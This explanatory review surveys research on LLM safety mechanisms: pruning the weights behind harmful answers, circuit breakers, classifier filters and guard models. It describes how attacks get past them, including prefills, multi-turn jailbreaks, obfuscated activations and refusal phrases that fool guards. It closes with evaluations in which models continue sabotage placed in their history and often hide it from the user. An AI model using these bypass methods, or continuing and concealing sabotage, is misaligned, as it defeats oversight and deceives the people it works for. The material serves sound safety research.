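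Many of the weights that help with harmful answers also help with everything else. To protect ordinary abilities, Orgad and colleagues computed the scores again on 412 harmless instructions with good answers. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction might matter. They then pruned

(top fraction q for harmful answers) minus (top fraction p for harmless ones)

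and chose p and q on separate validation requests, aiming for a low harm score and little loss of accuracy on trivia questions. What remained to prune was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

### What the pruned models could still do

Pruning could reduce harmful answers just by making the models refuse more, so the most useful test disabled refusal and also supplied a prefill. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and relevant it was. The results are averages of these scores, not attack success rates.

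On validation requests from the same collection as the pruning data, the best settings reduced the harm score by 82% to 95% and lowered trivia accuracy by no more than five percentage points. With the settings chosen in advance, the harm score fell less on a different set of requests. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). The 32B model in particular could still produce a good deal of harmful material.

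After a prefill alone, the pruned models tended to abandon the answer and refuse. When they were also prevented from refusing, they often wrote incoherent or repetitive text. Their other abilities mostly survived. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14B Qwen. The largest losses were in following instructions.

Several controls suggest that the effect Orgad and colleagues found is specific to the weights they pruned. Pruning random weights, matched for number, size and place in the model, changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harm less, especially in the Qwen models when refusal was disabled.

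Orgad and colleagues also ran this procedure on the weights behind correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions. As they pruned more of these weights, the models' harmful answers deteriorated roughly in step with their trivia accuracy. The weights that store facts seem to serve many other functions too. So the method can isolate something needed to produce harmful answers, but there is no sign that it can isolate the facts in them. General trivia is a broad target, though, and the result does not rule out removing a narrower body of knowledge.

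The model also uses the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers. The researchers chose which weights to prune using examples from one category, such as malware, excluding any that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Pruning still substantially reduced answers in almost every other category, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights found from different categories overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the trivia weights.

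This shared mechanism does not account for all bad behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment). Pruning the weights for harmful answers before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Pruning a different set of weights, identified from the bad advice itself, reduced it much more, and the models still learned to give the bad advice.

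### A double dissociation

Neuroscientists use the term double dissociation when one injury impairs ability A and spares ability B, while another impairs B and spares A. Orgad and colleagues report the same pattern for refusing and generating:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | 85% | 0.55 (with prefill) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generation pruned | 99% | 0.04 (with prefill) |
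| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal pruned | 6% | 0.73 (no prefill) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unpruned | 100% | 0.17 (with prefill) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, generation pruned | 100% | 0.00 (with prefill) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusal pruned | 4% | 0.78 (no prefill) |

The test with refusal disabled is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than these figures, because the pruned models often neither refused nor complied. If a single mechanism controlled both, a model that didn't refuse should comply. These figures alone would also fit a single mechanism, with one kind of pruning making the model more likely to refuse and the other making it more likely to comply.

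Pruning generation also left most of the models' understanding of harm in place, although their refusals hid it at first. When asked only to explain why a request was harmful, pruned Llama refused every time and pruned Qwen refused 99% of the time. When a prefill got them past the refusal, their explanations scored 4.2 and 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.6 and 5.0 before pruning. Both still recognized most harmful requests, but Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

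Orgad and colleagues then tested where in the model each mechanism sits. From the full set of weights they had pruned, they pruned only those in a run of consecutive layers, and looked for the shortest run that came within 0.05 of the full effect. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model. For generation in Llama, it took half the layers. Pruning within a quarter of them left the harm score at 0.61, compared with 0.67 without pruning and 0.35 with full pruning. In the Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

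In this test, refusal seems to depend on a few layers, while generation seems to be spread through much of the model. But the comparison is not quite even, because the researchers searched for refusal with an older pruning method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the sparser one they developed and used for generation. Pruning a few layers with the older method probably removes far more weights than pruning the whole model with the sparser one, which would make the effect on refusal easier to reproduce in a short run of layers.

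### What preference training changes

Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind harmful answers were easier to isolate after refusal training than before, which would be unexpected if the training only added a gate. With a prefill, and with trivia accuracy allowed to fall by at most five points, pruning reduced the harm score of Llama-3.1-8B by 48% before post-training and by 92% after it.

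The saved stages of OLMo-3-7B show when this happens. Its post-training began with supervised training, continued with direct preference optimization and ended with reinforcement learning. The figures below come from the harder test, with refusal disabled and a prefill supplied:

| OLMo-3-7B after | Harm score before pruning | Reduction, losing at most 5 points of trivia accuracy | Reduction, losing at most 10 points |
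|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

With refusal left on, pruning the model after supervised training reduced harm by 82% after a prefill. Most of that came from a stronger gate, since less than half remained once the researchers disabled refusal. After preference optimization, pruning damaged generation itself. (OLMo-3 answers only about 44% of the trivia questions correctly, so a loss of ten points is more than a fifth of its accuracy.)

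The harm scores before pruning barely differ between the stages. Preference training seems to have rearranged how the model produces harmful answers without making it worse at producing them. Someone who gets past the refusal has a model about as capable as before, and only a further intervention such as pruning can make use of the change.

Safety training may be the cause, but the evidence is mixed. Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, support the idea. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced its harm score by only 12% within the five-point limit. The Qwen results fit less well. Pruning reduced harm in the 14B version by 93.5% before instruction training and 96.3% after it. Orgad and colleagues point out that the earlier version already refused many requests, and suspect that its pretraining data included examples of refusal. They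 also say that a controlled experiment is needed to separate the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. The OLMo-3 comparison is not such an experiment, because it follows a single sequence of training stages and each stage differs from the last in more than one way.

### The cost of pruning, and what fine-tuning restores

The pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient for much of the harmful output. When Orgad and colleagues kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, general knowledge and the ability to organize a text, none of which is specific to harm.

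Pruning also changes how the models respond to harmless requests that resemble ones they have learned to refuse. On ordinary questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B version apologized first in 73% of cases and the 32B version in 46%. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models rather than a defense ready for use. Among Qwen models, harmful generation could not be separated from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, but separation became easier as size increased to 14 and 32 billion. The study tested no larger models, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in today's leading models.

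Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests and answers to test whether the knowledge had survived. This largely restored harmful generation, as measured by StrongREJECT. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the models the content of the answers, so the models probably still had most of it after pruning.

The recovery was less complete than the score indicates. A language model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, on a scale of 1 to 10. After the same fine-tuning and a prefill, the unpruned models had a median rating of 9, while the pruned models received more ratings between 1 and 4. Asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, unpruned Llama described its features in detail, while the pruned version gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the first answer 0.95 and the second 0.81. It also scored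 a pruned model's poem condemning a genocide higher than the original model's poem praising it.

Pruning is therefore closer to suppression along the path than to removal. The answers that came back without substance could mean that the model had lost some competence, or that 30 examples were too few to repair the damage. Orgad and colleagues did not compare the pruned model with one that had never had the ability, which could have distinguished these explanations.

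## What do circuit breakers change?

Circuit breakers target the production of harmful text, as the pruning experiments did, but they use further training instead of deleting weights. Zou and colleagues say their main version, representation rerouting, makes models safer by removing their ability to produce harmful outputs. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the training disrupts harmful answers when the model's internal state looks harmful, and most of the ability seems to remain.

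### Training with two sets of text

The method needs a circuit breaker set and a retain set. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a model without safeguards write harmful requests and answers, and dropped any that closely resembled the requests in their test benchmark. The retain set, which holds text the model should keep processing as before, consisted of ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.

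Circuit breaker training requires the model to be in a state that leads to a harmful answer, but a harmful request may put a model that already refuses into a state that leads to refusal. The researchers therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that prompted them. This reduced Llama-3's average attack success rate across six test conditions from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Each training example goes through two copies of the model. One is the original, which stays fixed, and the other is the copy in training. Let a be the original's activations at some layer and b the trained copy's activations for the same text. Their cosine similarity is

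cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if a and b point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.

For text from the circuit breaker set, the loss is

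L_harm = max(0, cos(a, b))

Training lowers this loss by turning the activations away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. Turning them further brings no gain. The loss does not specify where the activations should go instead, which may be why the output is often incoherent. (RMU, the unlearning method on which Zou and colleagues built, pushes them towards a random vector.)

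For text from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

L_retain = ‖a − b‖

This penalizes any change, in size as well as direction. The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harm + α(t/2T) L_retain

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The weight on the harmful text falls from almost 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retained text rises from almost 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful text at first and gradually puts more weight on preserving everything else.

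The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, in the layers up to the 20th. The process took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Acting in the middle of an answer

Representation rerouting applies its loss to both the request and the answer in each harmful example, so it can change how the model processes harmful content anywhere in an answer, even if the model didn't refuse at the start. Unlike refusal training, it doesn't teach the model to produce particular words.

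Zou and colleagues checked this by giving the opening of a harmful answer to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without circuit breakers, and comparing the activations token by token. At layer 5, below the layers that the loss targets, the activations of the two versions stayed similar. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity dropped sharply within the supplied text, before the models had written anything. The norms of the activations also grew much larger, although the training did not target this.

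When the opening was slightly altered, Mistral-7B's activations changed only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues say this is common under attack, and that the model starts on harmful content but lapses into meaningless text before producing anything useful. They plotted only a few prompts, so the plots show that circuit breakers can act partway through an answer, but not how often this happens.

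Because the loss also covers requests, a harmful request may trigger the disruption before the answer begins, in which case circuit breakers block the start of the behavior. After a prefill, the answer has already started, so circuit breakers suppress it as it continues.

### Robustness and usefulness

Zou and colleagues tested two models under ten conditions, including plain requests, prefills and several kinds of jailbreak:

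| Measure | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers, prefill | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Harmful answers, activations shifted to weaken refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Harmful answers, average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
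| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

Judging by the results with shifted activations, circuit breakers seem to depend much less on the refusal mechanism than recovery training, which did little once Xie and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction. The comparison is only rough, because Zou and colleagues interfered with refusal in a different way and used different requests.

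Circuit breakers also worked against harmful actions. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests that asked Llama-3-8B to do harm by calling a software function, such as one that sends email. When they forced the model to begin its reply with the function's name, much like a prefill, circuit breakers cut compliance from 82% to 14%. Performance on a standard test of function calling did not fall.

The loss of usefulness is small but hard to measure precisely. *AnchorRep* (2026) retested the released Llama-3 model, which scored well above the original on MT-Bench, 7.20 against 6.44. Such a gain is unusual for safety training. A version retrained from the published recipe scored 0.18 below the original, so the released model's score may understate how much the recipe reduces usefulness. The loss is clearer in refusals of ordinary requests, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3, though Claude 3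 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and adding a probe that stops the answer when the activations look harmful. They trained the probe on the same data as the circuit breakers and set it to refuse about as many ordinary requests as the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers. Across five test conditions, the better of two probes lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. A probe doesn't change the model's abilities, so most of the reduction can be achieved without removing any.

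### Later tests

Circuit breakers have done well in some later tests. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with circuit breakers and tested the resulting model with automatically generated jailbreaks optimized against the original model. The jailbreaks worked on none of the 100 requests in one test set and only 10 of the 520 in another.

Circuit breakers have done much worse against attacks designed with more effort or with the defense in mind. Zou and colleagues tested an attack that directly alters the numerical form of the input, which requires access to the weights. It succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a stronger version and reached 100% on both models. Part of the increase came from counting an attack as successful if any of several answers was harmful; before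 that change, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%. The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to this method. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack unrealistic for models whose weights are private, but it matters for models that anyone can download.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses using attacks adapted to each one, with no limit on computing power. Against circuit breakers, they reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues had used. This shows that the model can still produce the harmful answers, though a worst-case test doesn't mean that an ordinary user would succeed in getting them.

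Attacks spread over several turns were a problem for circuit breakers even without access to the weights. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used an automated attacker that worked gradually toward each of ten harmful goals. An automated grader scored 54.2% of the attacker's attempts against the Llama-3 circuit breaker model as successful, only slightly fewer than against the original Llama-3. The grader was sometimes wrong, so the researchers carried out five successful conversations by hand to study them more closely. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

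### When the internal state looks harmless

Bullwinkel and colleagues used those five conversations to find out why the circuit breakers had not triggered. They trained a probe to tell activations on harmful answers from those on harmless ones, and it classified 99.9% of tokens correctly on new single-turn examples. They took the final, harmful answer from each conversation and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could see.

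The probe usually classified far more of the answer's tokens as harmful when only the last turn was visible than when two or more turns were. With the whole conversation visible, the activations were closer to those for harmless text. A direct request for the same content moved them back towards the harmful group. The answer's wording stayed the same, so the difference must have come from the context. Circuit breakers respond to the model's representation of a text, and the surrounding conversation can change whether that representation looks harmful.

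Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, reached a similar explanation with a different test. They used inputs optimized only to elicit harmful answers, and the circuit breaker model gave such answers to 95% of their test requests. Many separately trained harmfulness monitors also failed to flag the activations. Bailey and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers contain an "implicit harmfulness detector" and that the inputs worked by getting past it. Monitors that read the activations over the whole answer still caught most of these cases.

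The earlier formula for finishing an answer fits these results if d, the chance that the harmful state triggers the disruption, takes the place of the chances of turning back, and q is again the chance of finishing if nothing interrupts:

P(finish, given a start) = (1 − d) × q

If circuit breakers left q unchanged, d would have to be about 0.96 to explain the fall in Llama-3's prefill rate from 84.9% to 3.3%. In a conversation that keeps the internal state looking harmless, d would be much lower and most of the original ability would reappear. If circuit breakers had removed the ability, q would have fallen, and a harmless-looking context would not have restored it.

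The harms covered by the training data also affect d. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category. Training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other kinds of harm.

### Rerouting as an unlearning method

Researchers have also used representation rerouting for unlearning, where the forget set contains documents about a hazardous subject instead of harmful answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the biology questions in WMDP in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. When experts chose the forget set, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B and from 71.0% to 29.2% for Llama-3-8B, not far above chance.

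The side effects were larger in Llama than in Mistral. Mistral's scores fell by about three points in college biology and one point in college medicine. Llama's fell from 74.3% to 57.6% in biology and from 63.0% to 43.0% in medicine, so the disruption spread well into legitimate knowledge of related subjects.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) rated rerouting the best of eight unlearning methods at lowering hazardous knowledge while preserving general ability. But their most effective change to the model's weights or activations raised its accuracy on hazardous knowledge from 26% to 66%, compared with 70% before unlearning.

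### Evidence for suppression

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested rerouting on an ability that they knew was still there. They trained a model to answer school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then used rerouting to disrupt its activations when the password was absent. With the password, its accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original level. The knowledge was therefore still in the weights, and they describe it as "gated, not destroyed". (The rerouting here was meant to spare prompts with the password, so the result shows that rerouting can hide intact knowledge, not that it always leaves knowledge intact.)

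Without the password, none of the interventions tested, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning had recovered at least 90% on models with only the password lock. Failure to recover an ability after one round of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the ability was removed, since it can also happen when the ability is intact.

The measured recovery also depends on the type of question. On a similar model released by another group, changing the activations seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which multiple-choice option the model favored, but recovery was 35% when they required coherent written answers. Rerouting mainly damages longer writing, and a test that checks only a single letter can miss that damage.

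Circuit breakers can also help when a model has no stored knowledge to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to exclude text about hazardous biology. These models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, and adding circuit breakers gave some protection against this. That protection must come from disrupting how the model processes the information in the prompt.

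To count as removal, circuit breakers would have to leave a model needing as much training to regain an ability as a model that never had it would need to learn it. This would have to hold for several kinds of training and for written answers. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar comparison, and the amounts did not match. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on hazardous biology as models protected by the existing methods they tested, which were circuit breakers with and without an additional form of adversarial training.

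## What does a filter around the model leave in place?

A filter leaves the whole model in place, including its ability to produce the harmful answer, because adding or removing it changes none of the weights. A filter that rejects a request is an entry gate outside the model. One that cuts off an answer already under way is suppression along the path. In both cases,

P(user receives a harmful answer) = P(model writes it) × P(filter misses it, given that the model writes it)

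and the filter affects only the second factor.

### How the filters work

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues protected a model with two classifiers. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. They trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", which sets out the kinds of content to allow and block.

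The output classifier checked only the answer, and some harmful answers look harmless without the request that prompted them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as it is generated, together with the request. This took about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every answer. To reduce the compute, they added a probe that first scores every token, and only the exchanges it flags go on to a separate classifier.

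The probe is cheap because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Its score at each token is

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets w and b. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

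Training the probe is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentence and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position t in the training loss by

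exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the average score at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. If three positions have average scores of −3, −3 and 2, the first two get weights below 0.01 and the third gets about 0.99. In a harmful exchange, training then concentrates on the part that looks harmful and mostly ignores the innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a false alarm.

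For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

### Robustness, false refusals and cost

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties to people who could bypass the filters and get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

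| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic flagged | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. The last system had one in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, the expected number would be 3.7. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, it would be about 1.7, so finding one is little evidence that the last system is better than that.

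In about 1,700 hours of trying, no one found an attack that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail from the last system. Four attacks had done so against the first system. Participants in the bounty program also found no such attack on the two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The filters now refuse few harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues reported that their system refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare that refusal rate with 0.05% for the newest system. The new design probably accounts for little of the drop, since Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. These rates all include correctly refused harmful requests, so the rates of false refusal are even lower.

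The closest published figure to a block rate is an attack success rate of about 1.4%, measured with the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared, and they note that this may understate the attack success rate.

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model less competent. Two kinds of attack on the older system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The drop comes from the convoluted methods needed to avoid detection. The knowledge is still in the weights, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

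### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights, so comparing them shows what a filter blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and frontier AI development. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Mythos 5 and expects Fable 5 to be similarly aligned because the underlying model is the same.

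The cybersecurity filter uses the same two stages, a probe followed by a classifier. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Software that calls Fable 5 directly receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on the fallback.

Anthropic measured the underlying model's abilities with the safeguards off:

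| Cybersecurity test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average milestones reached out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| CyberGym, known vulnerabilities reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Fable 5 has no scores of its own on the cybersecurity tests. The filter triggered consistently across them, so Anthropic infers that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The full model therefore worked on a typical exploit for some time before the filter flagged it, and Anthropic's inference holds only if the model had achieved little of value by then.

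Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces the capability available but does not eliminate it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. This is consistent with the Firefox test, where Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a working exploit. However, Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which does not fit the reported claim.

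The additional filters make little difference outside the areas they target. On a broad set of harmful requests, without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its apps, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%. The refusal training that both models share accounts for most of those harmless responses.

To test whether attackers could get past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect a block and not a lack of ability. Anthropic and most of the outside testers found the filter very hard but not impossible to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute got past it on single questions within hours, but in its first few days could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks.

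Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, also have identical weights, and flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. The underlying model improved, producing working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only the public version would have missed this improvement, because the filter sends flagged requests to the weaker model.

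### An ability hidden by refusal training

Anthropic also tests helpful-only models. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5 ran two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. Each scenario had nine runs on imitation social media platforms and 70 success criteria, such as posting at realistic times for the supposed location. The model met 67.1% of the criteria in the first scenario and 46.8% in the second. Fully trained models refused essentially from the first turn, so testing only those would have shown that they refuse to start but almost nothing about how well they could run a campaign.

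This comparison is less controlled than the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the helpful-only model was trained differently and so has different weights. The gap is still large enough to make refusal the obvious explanation.

The helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, meeting 73.3% of the criteria in one and 55.1% in the other. A filter that redirected requests for influence campaigns to Opus 4.8 would therefore send them to a more competent model, and any protection would have to come from that model's refusals.

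None of these scores measures influence over real people. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed to have become too easy.

### Guards that mistake a refusal for safety

Many filters are themselves language models, known as guard models, and their training can give them shortcuts too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models by adding a refusal phrase to harmful answers and changing nothing else. They defined the failure rate as the share of all harmful answers for which at least one of three such phrases changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

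WildGuard-7B originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers. Its failure rate with the phrase at the start was 37.7%, so the phrases hid more than half of the harmful answers it had caught. Adding neutral sentences instead gave a failure rate of 0.7%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had the same weakness to a lesser degree, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

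The likely cause is the training data. Developers often collect harmless answers from models that refuse and harmful ones from models without safeguards. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful", so a guard could learn that refusal language means an answer is safe. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers, including explanations of harm and offers of other help, had failure rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates with neutral sentences. The guards also differ in other ways, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

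Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the guards without retraining their weights. They gave each attention head and neuron an on/off switch, then trained the switches to separate the parts that reproduced the guard's correct verdicts from those that reproduced its mistakes. Turning off the second group cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% on the main test set. Accuracy on unaltered answers barely changed, and the guards could still recognize genuine refusals. The repair worked better on some guards than others, and the smallest GuardReasoner model still failed 11.7% of the time.

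This shortcut could make a guard fail on the same answers as the model it protects. In the late-text test by Lyu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat usually continued with harmful content even after a refusal had begun. A guard that treats refusal language as a sign of safety is especially likely to let such an answer through. The formula for the combined system would then need a higher miss rate than the guard's rate on ordinary harmful answers.

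### The case for filters

A developer can change a filter without retraining the model behind it. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers can revise the constitution and use it to generate new training data for the filter as threats change. Anthropic has both tightened and relaxed Fable's filters. When it brought Fable 5 back into service, it added a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. With Fable 5.1, it began letting every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocked the search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Fable 5.1 also blocks defensive work less than Fable 5 did at launch.

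Filters also let a developer give different people different access to the same model. The skills that help an attacker exploit a flaw also help a defender find and fix it. Removing those skills from the weights would take them away from both, but Anthropic can lift the filter for organizations it has vetted.

These advantages depend on the developer controlling every route to the model. On its own servers, a company can keep the filter's workings private and respond when someone gets past it. As with Any-Depth Alignment, the protection fails once someone else has the weights, so a safety argument that relies on filters must also address the security of the weights. In its June assessment, Anthropic judged that a determined and highly capable state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

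## If a model is placed midway through misconduct, does it carry on?

A model sometimes continues misconduct that it shows no sign of starting by itself. In one set of tests, Claude Mythos 5 never sabotaged a research task unprompted, but when the task history showed sabotage already under way, it actively continued 14% of the time.

The evidence so far has mostly concerned single answers. An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, for example by reading files and running commands, and each turn becomes part of the context for the next. An agent that takes a bad first step therefore has many chances to turn back. But if safety training acts mainly on that first step, there may be little to stop the agent from continuing after it.

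### How a continuation test works

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a continuation test on research sabotage. The model works as a research agent inside an AI company, and the history it is given contains actions, and sometimes reasoning, that compromise safety research. The main measure is the share of runs in which a grader judges that the model actively continues the sabotage. In the other runs, the model may have reported and fixed the sabotage, or simply worked on the task.

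AISI also runs an unprompted version, with no sabotage in the history. Together the two tests estimate the two factors introduced earlier for a single answer:

P(sustained sabotage) = P(start) × P(continue, given a start)

The estimate is rough because the continuation test uses a synthetic start. A model that began the sabotage itself might be more likely to continue than one placed partway through it.

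### Starting and continuing

No one has caught these models starting sabotage unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran an early form of the unprompted test on four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, and found no confirmed sabotage. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reports that unnamed outside testers also found no unprompted sabotage. In June, AISI found none by Mythos 5.

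A model that never sabotages a task during a test may still do so at a low rate. If a model sabotaged 1% of its tasks, a test of 300 runs (an invented number) would find no sabotage about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The continuation tests gave higher figures:

| Card and model | Actively continued sabotage | Hid it from the user, among continued cases |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 12% | 65% |
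| April 2026, Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 7% | not given |
| April 2026, Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% |
| June 2026, Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| June 2026, Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |
| June 2026, Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |

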